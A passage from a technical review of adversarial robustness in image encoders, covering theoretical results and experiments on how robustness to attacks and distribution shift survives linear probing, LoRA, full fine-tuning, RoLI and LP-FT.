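The embedding shift is more useful as a warning than as a guarantee. The ImageNet encoder had a shift of 1.27 on ImageNet itself and 53.2 on pictures of clothing, where its robust accuracy was zero. Nern and colleagues think the main cause is that the clothing pictures are tiny and had to be enlarged to ImageNet's resolution. Measuring the shift requires neither labels nor an output layer, so a developer could do it before building anything on the encoder. But the shift is only a rough guide, since the CIFAR-100 encoder's was twice as large on clothing as on scenes while its robust accuracy was nearly the same.

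The bound also suggests keeping the output weights small. When the team penalised large weights, the longest row for CIFAR-10 shrank from 4.4 to 2.1 and the loss added by attacks fell from 0.74 to 0.46. But shrinking all the weights equally reduces the added loss without changing any of the model's answers, so this drop does not show that the model classified more attacked images correctly.

The theory assumes that the encoder stays frozen, and real systems break this assumption more often than any other. Full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised the CIFAR-100 encoder's shift from 0.98 to 8.93, so a shift measured before fine-tuning is a poor guide to the model afterwards.

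### Feature purification

The bound does not explain why an encoder trained on one set of images should have stable embeddings on another. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes that adversarial training "purifies" the network's hidden units, so that each responds to a single feature. The paper builds on work by Allen-Zhu and Li on supervised networks.

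Their analysis uses a sparse-coding model, in which an image is a mixture of a few features out of many possible ones:

$$z = Mx + \xi$$

Here x lists the strengths of d features, of which only about k are present in any one image. M is a fixed rotation that mixes the features into pixels, and ξ is noise. The label depends only on x. The network has two layers. Each hidden unit outputs zero unless its input passes a threshold, which screens out the noise.

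Suppose one hidden unit responds to whiskers, wheels and leaves. The whiskers in a cat picture switch it on, and an attacker can then change its output by adding faint traces of wheels or leaves. If each unit responds to only one feature, the wheel and leaf units stay off, because a small perturbation cannot push them past their thresholds. The attacker can then affect the network's output only through features already in the picture.

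A simple case shows the size of the advantage. If every feature has a weight of 1, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can change the output by ε times the square root of the number of features within reach. With 10 features present and purified units, this is about 3.2ε. If features instead share hidden units in fixed groups of ten, each feature that is present exposes nine others, so the attacker can reach 100 features and change the output by 10ε.

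Ordinary training does not require purified units, since many networks with mixed units also come close to the lowest possible clean loss. Yue Xing and colleagues prove that nearly all units must be purified in a network whose adversarial loss is close to the lowest possible. Their proof does not show that training will produce such a network.

Mixed units also make contrastive learning vulnerable, almost entirely through pairs of different images. If an attacker adds a trace of a wheel to one view of a cat, that view's similarity to a picture of a car changes, but its similarity to the other view of the cat barely does, because the other view has no wheel. In a simulation with 1,000 features, 10 of them present at a time, the loss under attack on pairs of different images rose from 0.83 with one feature per unit to 0.99 with ten. The clean loss stayed at 0.74, and the loss on matching pairs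 hardly changed.

For a new task, the developer freezes the hidden layer and trains a new output layer on clean images. If every hidden unit is purified, an attack adds a loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$, so the new model is robust without further adversarial training. With ordinary pretraining, some encoders that reach the lowest possible pretraining loss provably leave the new model much more vulnerable. Ordinary pretraining therefore does not ensure robustness, although it could still produce a robust model by chance.

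The experiments used a ResNet-18 and PGD attacks at 8/255. The final task was always CIFAR-10, with a new output layer trained on clean images. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Pretraining images | Ordinary | Adversarial, with labels | Adversarial, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 / 0.1 | 84.7 / 42.9 | 83.1 / 39.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6 / 0.0 | 64.9 / 10.8 | 74.9 / 18.5 |
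| Tiny ImageNet | 84.0 / 0.1 | 32.3 / 13.1 | 77.4 / 15.0 |

The top row shows strong inheritance, but its "new" task uses the same images as pretraining. On new images, robust accuracy dropped to between 10.8% and 18.5%. The CIFAR-100 encoder in the previous table kept 42.2% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. That encoder was larger and trained differently, so how much robustness passes on evidently depends on details that the sparse-coding model leaves out.

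For a foundation model, the most doubtful assumption is that pretraining and the new task share the same features, represented by the same M. This may be reasonable if both use ordinary photographs, but less so if one uses photographs and the other tissue samples. The theory also requires sparsity, meaning that each image contains only a few of the features. If every image contained every feature, the attacker could reach all of them anyway and purification would not help.

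### Robust and non-robust features in context

The remaining proofs concern transformers that adapt to a new task through in-context learning, in which the model receives a few labelled examples along with the item to classify, and its weights stay fixed. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) examines whether a model can learn from clean examples this way and still classify an attacked item correctly.

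In this theory, an image has two kinds of useful features. A robust feature, such as the shape of an animal, is strongly related to the label and too large for a small attack to reverse. A non-robust feature, such as a faint texture, is only weakly related to the label and small enough for such an attack to reverse. Hundreds of non-robust features together can still predict the label well.

The model is a single layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax of an ordinary transformer. It trains on d tasks, each with one robust feature and d − 1 non-robust ones. The robust feature differs in every task, so the model cannot memorise it and has to infer it from the examples.

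Kumano and colleagues solved for the best weights exactly. After ordinary pretraining, the model adds up the new item's features with equal weight. This gives the right answer on clean data because the analysis assumes that the sign of every useful feature has already been set to point towards the correct label. After adversarial pretraining, the model weights each feature roughly in proportion to its average strength in the examples. A feature of strength α then contributes about α² to the score, so strong features count for much more than weak ones.

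For example, take one robust feature of strength 160/255, 100 non-robust features of strength 8/255, and an attacker who can lower each by 12/255. Counting in units of 1/255:

| Pretraining | Clean score | Most the attack can remove | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 + 100 × 8 = 960 | 101 × 12 = 1,212 | −252 (wrong) |
| Adversarial | 160² + 100 × 8² = 32,000 | 12 × (160 + 800) = 11,520 | 20,480 (right) |

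The adversarially pretrained model also fails if there are enough non-robust features. For features of these strengths and an attack budget about as large as a non-robust feature, Kumano and colleagues put the limit at roughly 400 non-robust features for each robust one, compared with roughly 20 after ordinary pretraining. Both figures ignore constant factors. If the attack in pretraining is too strong, the best weights are all zero, and the model makes no prediction.

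They tested the single-layer models on pairs of classes. On handwritten digits, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% and lowered clean accuracy only from 94% to 93%. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 21% to 34% under a large attack budget of 0.1 of the brightness range. That is still below the 50% that a two-class model would score under any attack by always giving the same answer.

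The adversarially pretrained model's reliance on robust features has two drawbacks. Suppose the robust feature points to the wrong class in 5% of images, while the non-robust features are always right. The ordinary model can use the non-robust features to classify those images correctly, but the adversarially pretrained model relies on the robust feature and gets them wrong. The adversarially pretrained model also needs more examples to match the ordinary model's clean accuracy. In the case that Kumano and colleagues analyse, the ordinary model's chance of error falls exponentially with the number of examples N, while the adversarially pretrained model's falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$.

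Real encoders differ from this model in almost every part of the set-up. They have many layers with softmax attention, their features range gradually from weak to strong, and they rarely learn from labelled examples in the input.

### Optimal robustness for Gaussian mixtures

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) removed some of these restrictions. Its proof allows several layers and features of any strength. It also covers the error rate under attack, whereas the earlier theorems covered only the average score.

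Each task has two classes whose images form bell-shaped clouds around opposite points. All tasks share the same mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, but each task rotates them in a different random direction. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget smaller than the length of μ. For such a task, the classifier with the lowest possible error under attack gives the features the weights

$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

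before the task's rotation. The number τ is zero when there is no attacker and grows with the budget. If the features vary independently, feature i gets the weight $\mu_i / (\sigma_i^2 + \tau)$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance.

Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 1 and 10, because the second feature varies so little. For an attack budget of about 0.51, τ is 1 and the best weights are about 0.5 and 0.1. The classifier with weights 1 and 10 is right 92% of the time on clean data and about 1% of the time under attack. The classifier with the smaller weights is right 85% of the time on clean data and 69% under attack.

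Kumano proves that an adversarially pretrained linear transformer can learn to compute the second kind of classifier from clean examples of a task it has never met. With T pretraining tasks and N examples per task, its error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

The proof requires at least as many layers as there are distinct variances among the useful features, and it assumes that training finds the best weights. Kumano's proof that gradual training reaches these weights covers only a two-layer model in which a single weight matrix changes.

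Ordinary pretraining cannot reach the same robustness even with unlimited tasks and examples, because more data only brings the model closer to the weights for τ = 0. The exception is when all the useful features have the same variance, because both sets of weights then point in the same direction. This result does not apply to encoders that get adversarial training after pretraining, as in FARE.

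In a simulation with 100 dimensions and 1,000 examples per task, the adversarially pretrained model had 77.6% robust accuracy, compared with 45.1% for the ordinary model. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 94.0% compared with 98.4%. Kumano proves that some loss of clean accuracy remains even with unlimited data, unless the useful features all have the same variance.

The number of examples needed for robust prediction also grows with the input size, $d$. In high dimensions, one example is enough for ordinary prediction to get within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, but the constant of proportionality is unknown, so the number of examples needed could be much larger or smaller.

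Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention and tested them on pairs of classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, barely better than guessing, and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. These models received each image as 512 summary numbers, and the attacker could change only those numbers, so the attack was easier to defend against than one on every pixel.

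The theory's strongest assumption is that every new task is a rotated copy of the old ones, with the same means and variances. This isn't guaranteed to hold when a developer moves an encoder from web photographs to satellite images. Features that were strong and reliable in pretraining may be faint in the new images, a case the optimality proof does not cover.

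## Whether adversarial robustness survives fine-tuning of image classifiers

Most of the results so far on robustness transferring to new tasks concern encoders whose weights stay fixed, but many developers fine-tune every weight. The test of built-in robustness is how much of it remains after ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, and the results are mostly discouraging. When developers use adversarial training on the new task instead, whether a robust encoder is still a better starting point depends on the task, the fine-tuning method and how much data the encoder was pretrained on.

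### Ordinary fine-tuning of a robust encoder

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) divided robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers into 17 blocks each, then reset the blocks nearest the output and retrained them on clean images. Robust accuracy at 8/255 stayed the same or rose slightly when they reset only the last few blocks, but dropped suddenly when they reset more. The robustness evidently came from the earlier layers, which stay fixed during linear probing but change during full fine-tuning.

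They then moved the CIFAR-100 encoder to CIFAR-10. With the encoder frozen and a new output layer trained on clean images, the model had 72.1% clean and 17.7% robust accuracy. An ordinary encoder used in the same way had 83.1% and 0%. To fine-tune the whole network without losing the robustness, they added a penalty for moving the embeddings:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; L(x, y; w, \theta) + \lambda\,\big\|z_\theta(x) - z_{\theta^*}(x)\big\|_2$$

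Here w is the output layer, θ the encoder's current weights, θ* its original robust weights and z the embedding. Raising λ keeps the encoder closer to the original.

| Penalty λ | Clean (%) | Robust at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.001 | 86.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.0025 | 81.9 | 15.4 |
| 0.005 | 79.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 73.4 | 18.6 |
| Encoder frozen | 72.1 | 17.7 |

The top row is close to ordinary fine-tuning, and that model keeps almost no robustness. At λ = 0.005 the model is as robust as the frozen one, and its clean accuracy is seven points higher. The penalty adds little computation because it uses only clean images, and the original embeddings can be computed once and stored. But clean accuracy is still ten points lower than in the top row, which is a large loss for a fairly modest amount of robustness.

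Shafahi and colleagues also found that PGD can overstate robustness. They put a network with several hidden layers, instead of one linear layer, on top of an ordinary ImageNet encoder. With five hidden layers, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 6.6%, although the training involved no attacks. Accuracy fell back to 0% under a different attack, whose loss does not flatten out when the model is very confident. If a fine-tuned model shows a small amount of robustness and has been tested only with PGD, that robustness may therefore not be real.

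A robust encoder can be at least as accurate as an ordinary one on clean images after fine-tuning. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, transferred robust and ordinary ImageNet networks to 12 classification tasks. With a frozen encoder, the robust networks had higher average accuracy on all 12, by as much as 21 points on CIFAR-100. With full fine-tuning, they were ahead on nine tasks, level on one and behind by 0.2 points or less on two. The comparison somewhat favored the robust networks, because Salman and colleagues chose the best attack budget for each task. For most tasks, that budget was very small. They did not attack the fine-tuned models, so the results don't show whether the features stay robust.

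### How much six fine-tuning methods preserve

The most detailed measurements are in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* by Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023). They compared six ways of adapting an encoder, from the most trainable weights to the fewest:

- full fine-tuning;
- adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted after each layer's main block;
- LoRA;
- bias tuning, which updates only the constants that each layer adds to its output;
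- visual prompt tuning, which adds ten trainable vectors to the input of every layer;
- linear probing.

They applied each to two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. The robust versions were adversarially pretrained on ImageNet-1K with perturbations of up to 4/255. The table gives percentage accuracy on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, under ten-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. "Clean" and "attacked" refer to the images used in fine-tuning.

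| Method | Swin, robust start, clean | Swin, robust start, attacked | Swin, ordinary start, attacked | ViT, robust start, clean | ViT, robust start, attacked | ViT, ordinary start, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.2 | 49.1 | 34.8 | 6.4 | 36.7 | 25.9 |
| Adapters | 3.9 | 52.7 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 46.5 | 10.9 |
| LoRA | 1.5 | 50.3 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 45.2 | 1.1 |
| Bias tuning | 0.8 | 52.4 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 47.2 | 16.1 |
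| Prompt tuning | 11.5 | 53.1 | 18.4 | 9.0 | 46.8 | 9.9 |
| Linear probing | 47.1 | 54.5 | 0.6 | 32.7 | 48.2 | 0.5 |

After being adapted on clean images, the robust Swin retained a robust accuracy of 47.1% with a linear probe but 0.2% with full fine-tuning. The linear probe's clean accuracy was only about three points lower, at 85.0% compared with 87.9%.

The lighter methods were surprisingly bad at preserving robustness. LoRA preserved much less than a linear probe, even though both leave the original weights in place. A small correction in every layer is evidently enough to make the embeddings unstable again. When a robust encoder has been adapted with LoRA on clean images, it is safer to assume that it has lost most of its robustness unless it still withstands attacks in testing.

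Results on CIFAR-10 were less clear. The linear probe kept 21.9% robust accuracy on Swin and 19.9% on ViT, but its clean accuracy was about eight points lower than with full fine-tuning. On ViT, LoRA kept 21.6% robust accuracy with 97.8% clean accuracy, better than the linear probe on both measures.

These tests probably make ordinary fine-tuning look a little worse than it is, because the encoders were trained at 4/255 and the attack used 8/255. More of the inherited robustness might remain at 4/255, but Hua and colleagues do not report that test for models fine-tuned on clean images.

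### Inherited and newly acquired robustness

A model's robustness after adversarial fine-tuning comes partly from the pretrained encoder and partly from the fine-tuning itself. Hua and colleagues separate the two by subtracting robust accuracy after clean fine-tuning from robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning. On Caltech256, the fully fine-tuned Swin had 49.1% robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning and 0.2% after clean fine-tuning, so they attribute 99% of its robustness to adversarial fine-tuning. The share is 78% for prompt tuning and 13% for linear probing.

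The robust start mattered more than the 99% implies. Clean fine-tuning destroys robustness that adversarial fine-tuning might have preserved, so the 0.2% is a poor estimate of what the encoder contributed. A better comparison is with an ordinary Swin given the same adversarial fine-tuning. It reached 34.8%, so the robust start added about 14 points, or nearly 30% of the final figure. On CIFAR-10, the same comparison gives a gain of about seven points for Swin and only one for ViT.

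Starting from a robust encoder helps the lighter fine-tuning methods far more than it helps full fine-tuning. None of them reached 20% on Caltech256 from an ordinary encoder, and most nearly failed, but they all beat full fine-tuning when the encoder was already robust. This makes sense if methods that can change only a little depend mostly on the robustness already in the encoder.

Linear probing depends the most on robustness inherited from pretraining, and it lost more accuracy than LoRA when the attack got stronger. On Stanford Dogs, an adversarially trained linear probe had 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 63.3% for LoRA. At 8/255, the probe fell to 30.9% and LoRA to 32.4%. Hua and colleagues suggest that the probe lost its lead because the encoder had never trained against attacks above 4/255. If so, developers who expect attacks stronger than those used in pretraining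 cannot rely on inherited robustness alone.

### Ordinary starting points

Adversarial pretraining takes a lot of compute, so Hua and colleagues tested whether ordinary pretraining on much more data could replace it. They used a CLIP encoder trained on about two billion image–text pairs, but the extra data did not help. With adversarial full fine-tuning on Caltech256, the CLIP model had 5.3% robust accuracy, compared with 25.9% for the ordinary ImageNet model and 36.7% for the robust one. On CIFAR-10, CLIP also had lower robust accuracy than the ordinary ImageNet model, but the gap was smaller.

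The CLIP model's clean accuracy on Caltech256 was only 37.2%, which suggests that training failed and does not show that the model's features are useless for robust models. Ngnawé and colleagues used Epsilon-Scheduling to raise a CLIP transformer's robust accuracy at 8/255 on the same dataset from 7.3% to 33.7%.

Choosing which weights to train may also partly remedy the poor results of the lighter methods. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports that 5% of the weights in a ViT-B received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The paper's method, SAFT, runs one epoch of adversarial training to find these weights, then trains only them and freezes the rest. All the encoders had ordinary ImageNet-1K pretraining. The table shows clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for ViT-B, in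 per cent.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 / 41.2 | 79.5 / 38.6 | 82.6 / 41.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1 / 22.6 | 60.8 / 19.8 | 62.6 / 21.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 58.8 / 14.9 | 55.5 / 4.9 | 54.4 / 14.3 |

SAFT nearly matches full fine-tuning under attack, so training few weights doesn't explain why the lighter methods fail. The choice of weights strongly affects robustness. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, accuracy was 11.9% after training a random 5% of weights, 25.4% after training the 5% with the largest gradients on clean images, and 44.4% with SAFT.

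LoRA's collapse on TinyImageNet fits the earlier results on Caltech256. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the distance between the new task and the pretraining data, but this is doubtful because TinyImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet pictures. The low resolution or the larger number of classes could be the cause instead. SAFT saves memory but not time, because it still has to compute every gradient. The experiments did not start from a robust model, so it is unknown whether updating so few weights would preserve inherited robustness better than LoRA does.

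John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned three ordinary ImageNet networks on clean images and found that accuracy under attack varied widely between datasets. But their PGD attack often reduced accuracy no more than random noise did. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy was 17.6% under PGD and 17.2% under noise. A working PGD attack should push an undefended network's accuracy far lower, so these results provide little evidence about robustness.

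### Robust linear initialisation

Fine-tuning normally begins with a random output layer. Its first gradients carry little useful information about the task, but they still change the encoder, and may damage robust features before the output layer has learned to use them. Hua and colleagues therefore propose robust linear initialisation, or RoLI, which has two stages:

1. freeze the robust encoder and train the output layer on attacked images;
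2. keep that output layer as the starting point and continue adversarial training with full fine-tuning or a lighter method.

For adapters and LoRA, the new modules are set to zero at the start of the second stage, so the model is initially identical to the linear probe from the first stage. These are the results for full fine-tuning of Swin, with clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD at 8/255, in per cent.

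| Dataset | Linear probe only | Random output layer | RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2 / 37.3 | 93.0 / 59.1 | 94.2 / 60.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7 / 25.5 | 74.4 / 35.6 | 76.3 / 37.4 |
| Caltech256 | 81.8 / 54.5 | 77.4 / 49.1 | 83.8 / 55.4 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 69.9 / 24.6 | 70.8 / 31.6 | 74.3 / 32.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 91.6 / 45.5 | 65.9 / 24.8 | 91.6 / 45.6 |
| Average | 79.0 / 37.5 | 76.3 / 40.0 | 84.0 / 46.3 |

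RoLI improved both scores on every dataset. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.3% to 57.0%, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on the others.

Two thirds of the average gain under PGD comes from Stanford Dogs, which is an unusual case. Its pictures come from ImageNet, so the encoder had already trained on these breeds and probably on some of the test pictures. RoLI also did no better there than the linear probe it started from. It mainly kept full fine-tuning from degrading a very good starting point. On the other four datasets, the average gain in robust accuracy was 2.6 points, most of it from Caltech256.

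RoLI's gains were smaller for the lighter methods (adapters, LoRA and bias tuning). Averaged over these and full fine-tuning, RoLI added 3.9 points of clean accuracy and 2.4 points of robust accuracy. On the bird dataset, it lowered robust accuracy under PGD for all three lighter methods, by up to four points.

RoLI also takes longer because it runs adversarial training twice. A faster version trains the initial output layer on clean images instead. On Caltech256, this version reached 52.9% robust accuracy, achieving a little over half of RoLI's improvement over random initialization. On CIFAR-10, it gave almost no improvement.

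### When a linear probe is enough

A developer can get some idea in advance of whether full fine-tuning is worthwhile. Hua and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on clean accuracy after ordinary training, using the relative difference

$$\frac{\text{acc(linear)} - \text{acc(full)}}{\text{acc(full)}}$$

and computed the same ratio for robust accuracy after adversarial training. For Swin on Caltech256, the linear probe's clean accuracy was 3% lower in relative terms and its robust accuracy was 11% higher. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 8% lower and its robust accuracy 37% lower. Across 51 models and five datasets, the correlation between the two ratios was 0.90.

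If a clean linear probe does nearly as well as clean full fine-tuning, the encoder's existing features suit the task, and an adversarially trained probe may be the best choice. This check requires no adversarial attacks. The correlation behind this rule is less reliable than it looks, though, because the calculation pairs every linear model with every fully fine-tuned one, so 11 models produce 30 points on CIFAR-10. It also covers only five datasets, so the rule is better used as a guide to what to try first.

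The amount of training data also matters. On small subsets of CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues found that a clean linear probe on a robust ImageNet encoder beat adversarial fine-tuning in both clean and robust accuracy. With more images per class, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust. A few images per class are apparently not enough to learn robustness from, so with that little data it is better to keep the robustness the encoder already has.

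### The benchmark of 40 encoders

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests robust starting weights much more broadly. It covers 40 pretrained encoders, six small datasets, two adversarial losses and three ways of fine-tuning: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for five epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. All the fine-tuning was adversarial, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The paper measures accuracy on clean images, on corrupted images and under AutoAttack in three norms, for a total of 7,200 measurements.

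The main ranking uses Borda scores, which give each model points according to how many other models it beats, summed over 30 combinations of dataset and test. Robustly pretrained encoders took the top three places in five-epoch fine-tuning and in linear probing, but after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth out of 80 entries. First place went to a ConvNeXt-B with ordinary supervised pretraining, fine-tuned with the TRADES loss.

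The details weaken both parts of this result, so it is a less serious objection to adversarial pretraining than it seems. The result suggests that a robust start is no longer an advantage after enough fine-tuning, in which case a developer might as well use the best ordinary encoder.

Even the best models did badly in the two settings that take less compute. Dividing the published totals by 30 gives an average accuracy of 30% for the best linear probe and 26% for the best model after five epochs, compared with 66% for the best model after 50 epochs. The training sets have between 1,020 and 6,922 images and each update used about 1,000 of them, so five epochs meant only about 5 to 35 updates.

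Borda scores are also misleading when many models fail. An EfficientNet came ninth in linear probing with an average accuracy of 3%, ahead of an EVA-02 model with 27%. A likely reason is that a model that predicts the same class for almost every image still gets a few per cent right under attack, and so beats a model that gets none right. Ranked by average accuracy, a robust encoder still came first in both settings, but ordinary encoders came second in both, and also third and fourth in linear probing.

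### Robust and ordinary starts with the same pretraining data

A simpler explanation for the best robust encoder's ninth place after 50 epochs is its smaller pretraining dataset. All five robust encoders were pretrained only on ImageNet-1K. The eight entries ranked above the best of them were all pretrained on larger datasets, such as LAION-2B or ImageNet-22k, which has about ten times as many images as ImageNet-1K. The winning entry, a ConvNeXt-B, was pretrained on ImageNet-22k. The best robust entry had the same architecture and finished ahead of every other entry pretrained on ImageNet-1K alone.

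Five architectures appear in both a robust and an ordinary ImageNet-1K version, so the published totals allow a fairer comparison. The table shows the average accuracy over all datasets and tests, in per cent, for the ordinary version first and the robust version second. Each figure uses the better of the two losses.

| Architecture | Linear probing | Full, 5 epochs | Full, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
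| ConvNeXt-B | 18.7 / 11.3 | 21.4 / 11.2 | 54.7 / 55.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 14.6 / 25.2 | 18.4 / 25.8 | 52.0 / 49.0 |
| DeiT-S | 9.9 / 30.4 | 18.0 / 12.7 | 28.0 / 44.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 11.6 / 20.6 | 10.9 / 22.0 | 29.6 / 39.3 |
| ViT-B | 14.5 / 5.8 | 13.9 / 9.5 | 41.7 / 30.9 |

The effect of robust pretraining varied by model. For ConvNeXt-B after 50 epochs, it made almost no difference, while replacing ImageNet-1K with ImageNet-22k in ordinary pretraining raised the average from 54.7% to 66.0%, so more data helped much more. Robust pretraining raised the average by 16 points for DeiT-S and 10 points for ResNet-50, but lowered it by 11 points for ViT-B.

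Some of this variation probably has little to do with robustness. Different teams pretrained the ordinary and robust versions with different recipes. Each configuration also had the same 140 minutes for tuning its learning rate and other hyperparameters, which allows fewer trials for a large model than for a small one. This might explain why the robust ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B did so badly in the settings that used less compute.

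Clean and corrupted images also account for two fifths of the averages, and a robust start helps less on these. Ngnawé and colleagues found a clearer advantage for a robust ConvNeXt on aircraft under attack at the full budget, even when Epsilon-Scheduling helped the ordinary one. The two studies can both be right, because a robust start can matter a lot to a developer who expects strong attacks and very little to one who wants good average performance.

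*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also suggests changing the loss between pretraining and fine-tuning, because on five of the six datasets the best model built on a robust encoder was trained this way. However, all the robust encoders came from classic adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant switching to TRADES. TRADES also did better overall, including with ordinary encoders, so the benefit may come from TRADES itself rather than from the change.

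On satellite images of land use, the best configuration had over 80% accuracy in every test, including all three kinds of attack. Adversarial CLIP training failed badly on EuroSAT's satellite images, so this result is an encouraging sign that adversarial fine-tuning on the task itself can make up for what an encoder lacks. However, the land-use test set had only 420 images, and the two satellite datasets are different.

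None of the 40 encoders had more than about 90 million parameters, and none combined adversarial pretraining with more data than ImageNet-1K. The benchmark reports that robust encoders gained only 12% from medium to large size, compared with 43% for ordinary supervised ones, and suggests that robust pretraining may have limited returns at scale. The AdvXL results suggest that a shortage of pretraining data is the more likely cause of the smaller gain. Nobody seems to have compared the benchmark's winner with a robust ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which would be the natural test.

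## Whether robustness to changed conditions survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also erodes robustness to distribution shift, though more of it usually survives than of robustness to attacks. Encoders such as CLIP get their robustness to shift mainly from varied pretraining images. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tracked effective robustness epoch by epoch in large ResNets pretrained on JFT, a private Google collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. It rose at first, peaked partway through and then fell. By the end, none was left on ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

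Accuracy on shifted images rose throughout fine-tuning, but more slowly than the trend among ordinary models predicts for the same gain on ImageNet. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy under shift therefore had no reason to stop at the peak in robustness relative to that trend.

Reducing forgetting did not increase effective robustness, though forgetting had seemed a likely cause of its loss. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but left effective robustness no higher. Reusing the original output layer and changing the order of easy and hard examples did not help either.

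### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proposed a mechanism. They analysed a model with two linear layers, an encoder B and an output layer v, which predicts $v^\top Bx$ for an image x. If the right answer is y and the loss is the squared error, the gradient for the encoder is

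$$\nabla_B L = -2\,(y - v^\top Bx)\; v\,x^\top$$

A training step on x therefore changes the embedding of another image u in proportion to the dot product of x and u. If u is perpendicular to every training image, fine-tuning never changes its embedding. If the output layer starts out random, the errors are large at first, so the early steps change the encoder a lot. The output layer adjusts to the new embeddings of the training images and does not fit the embeddings that did not change.

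Suppose an image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the right answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pretrained encoder computes $x_1 + x_2$, so the ideal output weight is 2. In all the training images, $x_2$ is zero. Linear probing finds the weight 2 and gets every possible image right. Full fine-tuning from an output weight of 0.5, in very small steps, ends with an encoder that computes $1.55x_1 + x_2$ and an output weight of 1.29. The product of 1.55 and 1.29 is 2, so the model fits the training images perfectly, but it multiplies $x_2$ by 1.29 instead of 2.

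Kumar and colleagues prove that, with good pretrained features, a model of this kind has some error under shift throughout fine-tuning, so early stopping cannot remove it. They checked this on real networks by choosing the stopping point and learning rate that did best on the shifted test images themselves. Full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3% accuracy on those images, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

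Deep networks follow the theory only loosely. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the embeddings of familiar kinds of images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The embeddings of shifted images moved less, as predicted, but they clearly did not stay fixed.

### Linear probing before fine-tuning

If a bad initial output layer causes the damage, starting with a good one should prevent it. Kumar and colleagues train a linear probe first, then use it as the initial output layer when fine-tuning the whole network, a method they call LP-FT. In the example above, the output weight would start at 2, so the error would be zero and the encoder would never change. On the animal photographs, LP-FT moved the embeddings almost 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. RoLI, from the previous section, applies the same idea to adversarial training.

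The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six tasks and ten shifted test sets.

| Method | Original distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

LP-FT takes about as much compute as full fine-tuning because the linear probe is cheap.

Nearly nine tenths of linear probing's lead over full fine-tuning under distribution shift comes from three of the ten test sets: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, and one where models train on sketches and are tested on images that include photographs and paintings. On CIFAR-10.1, which closely imitates the CIFAR-10 test set, full fine-tuning beat linear probing by almost ten points. LP-FT did at least as well as full fine-tuning on all ten test sets.

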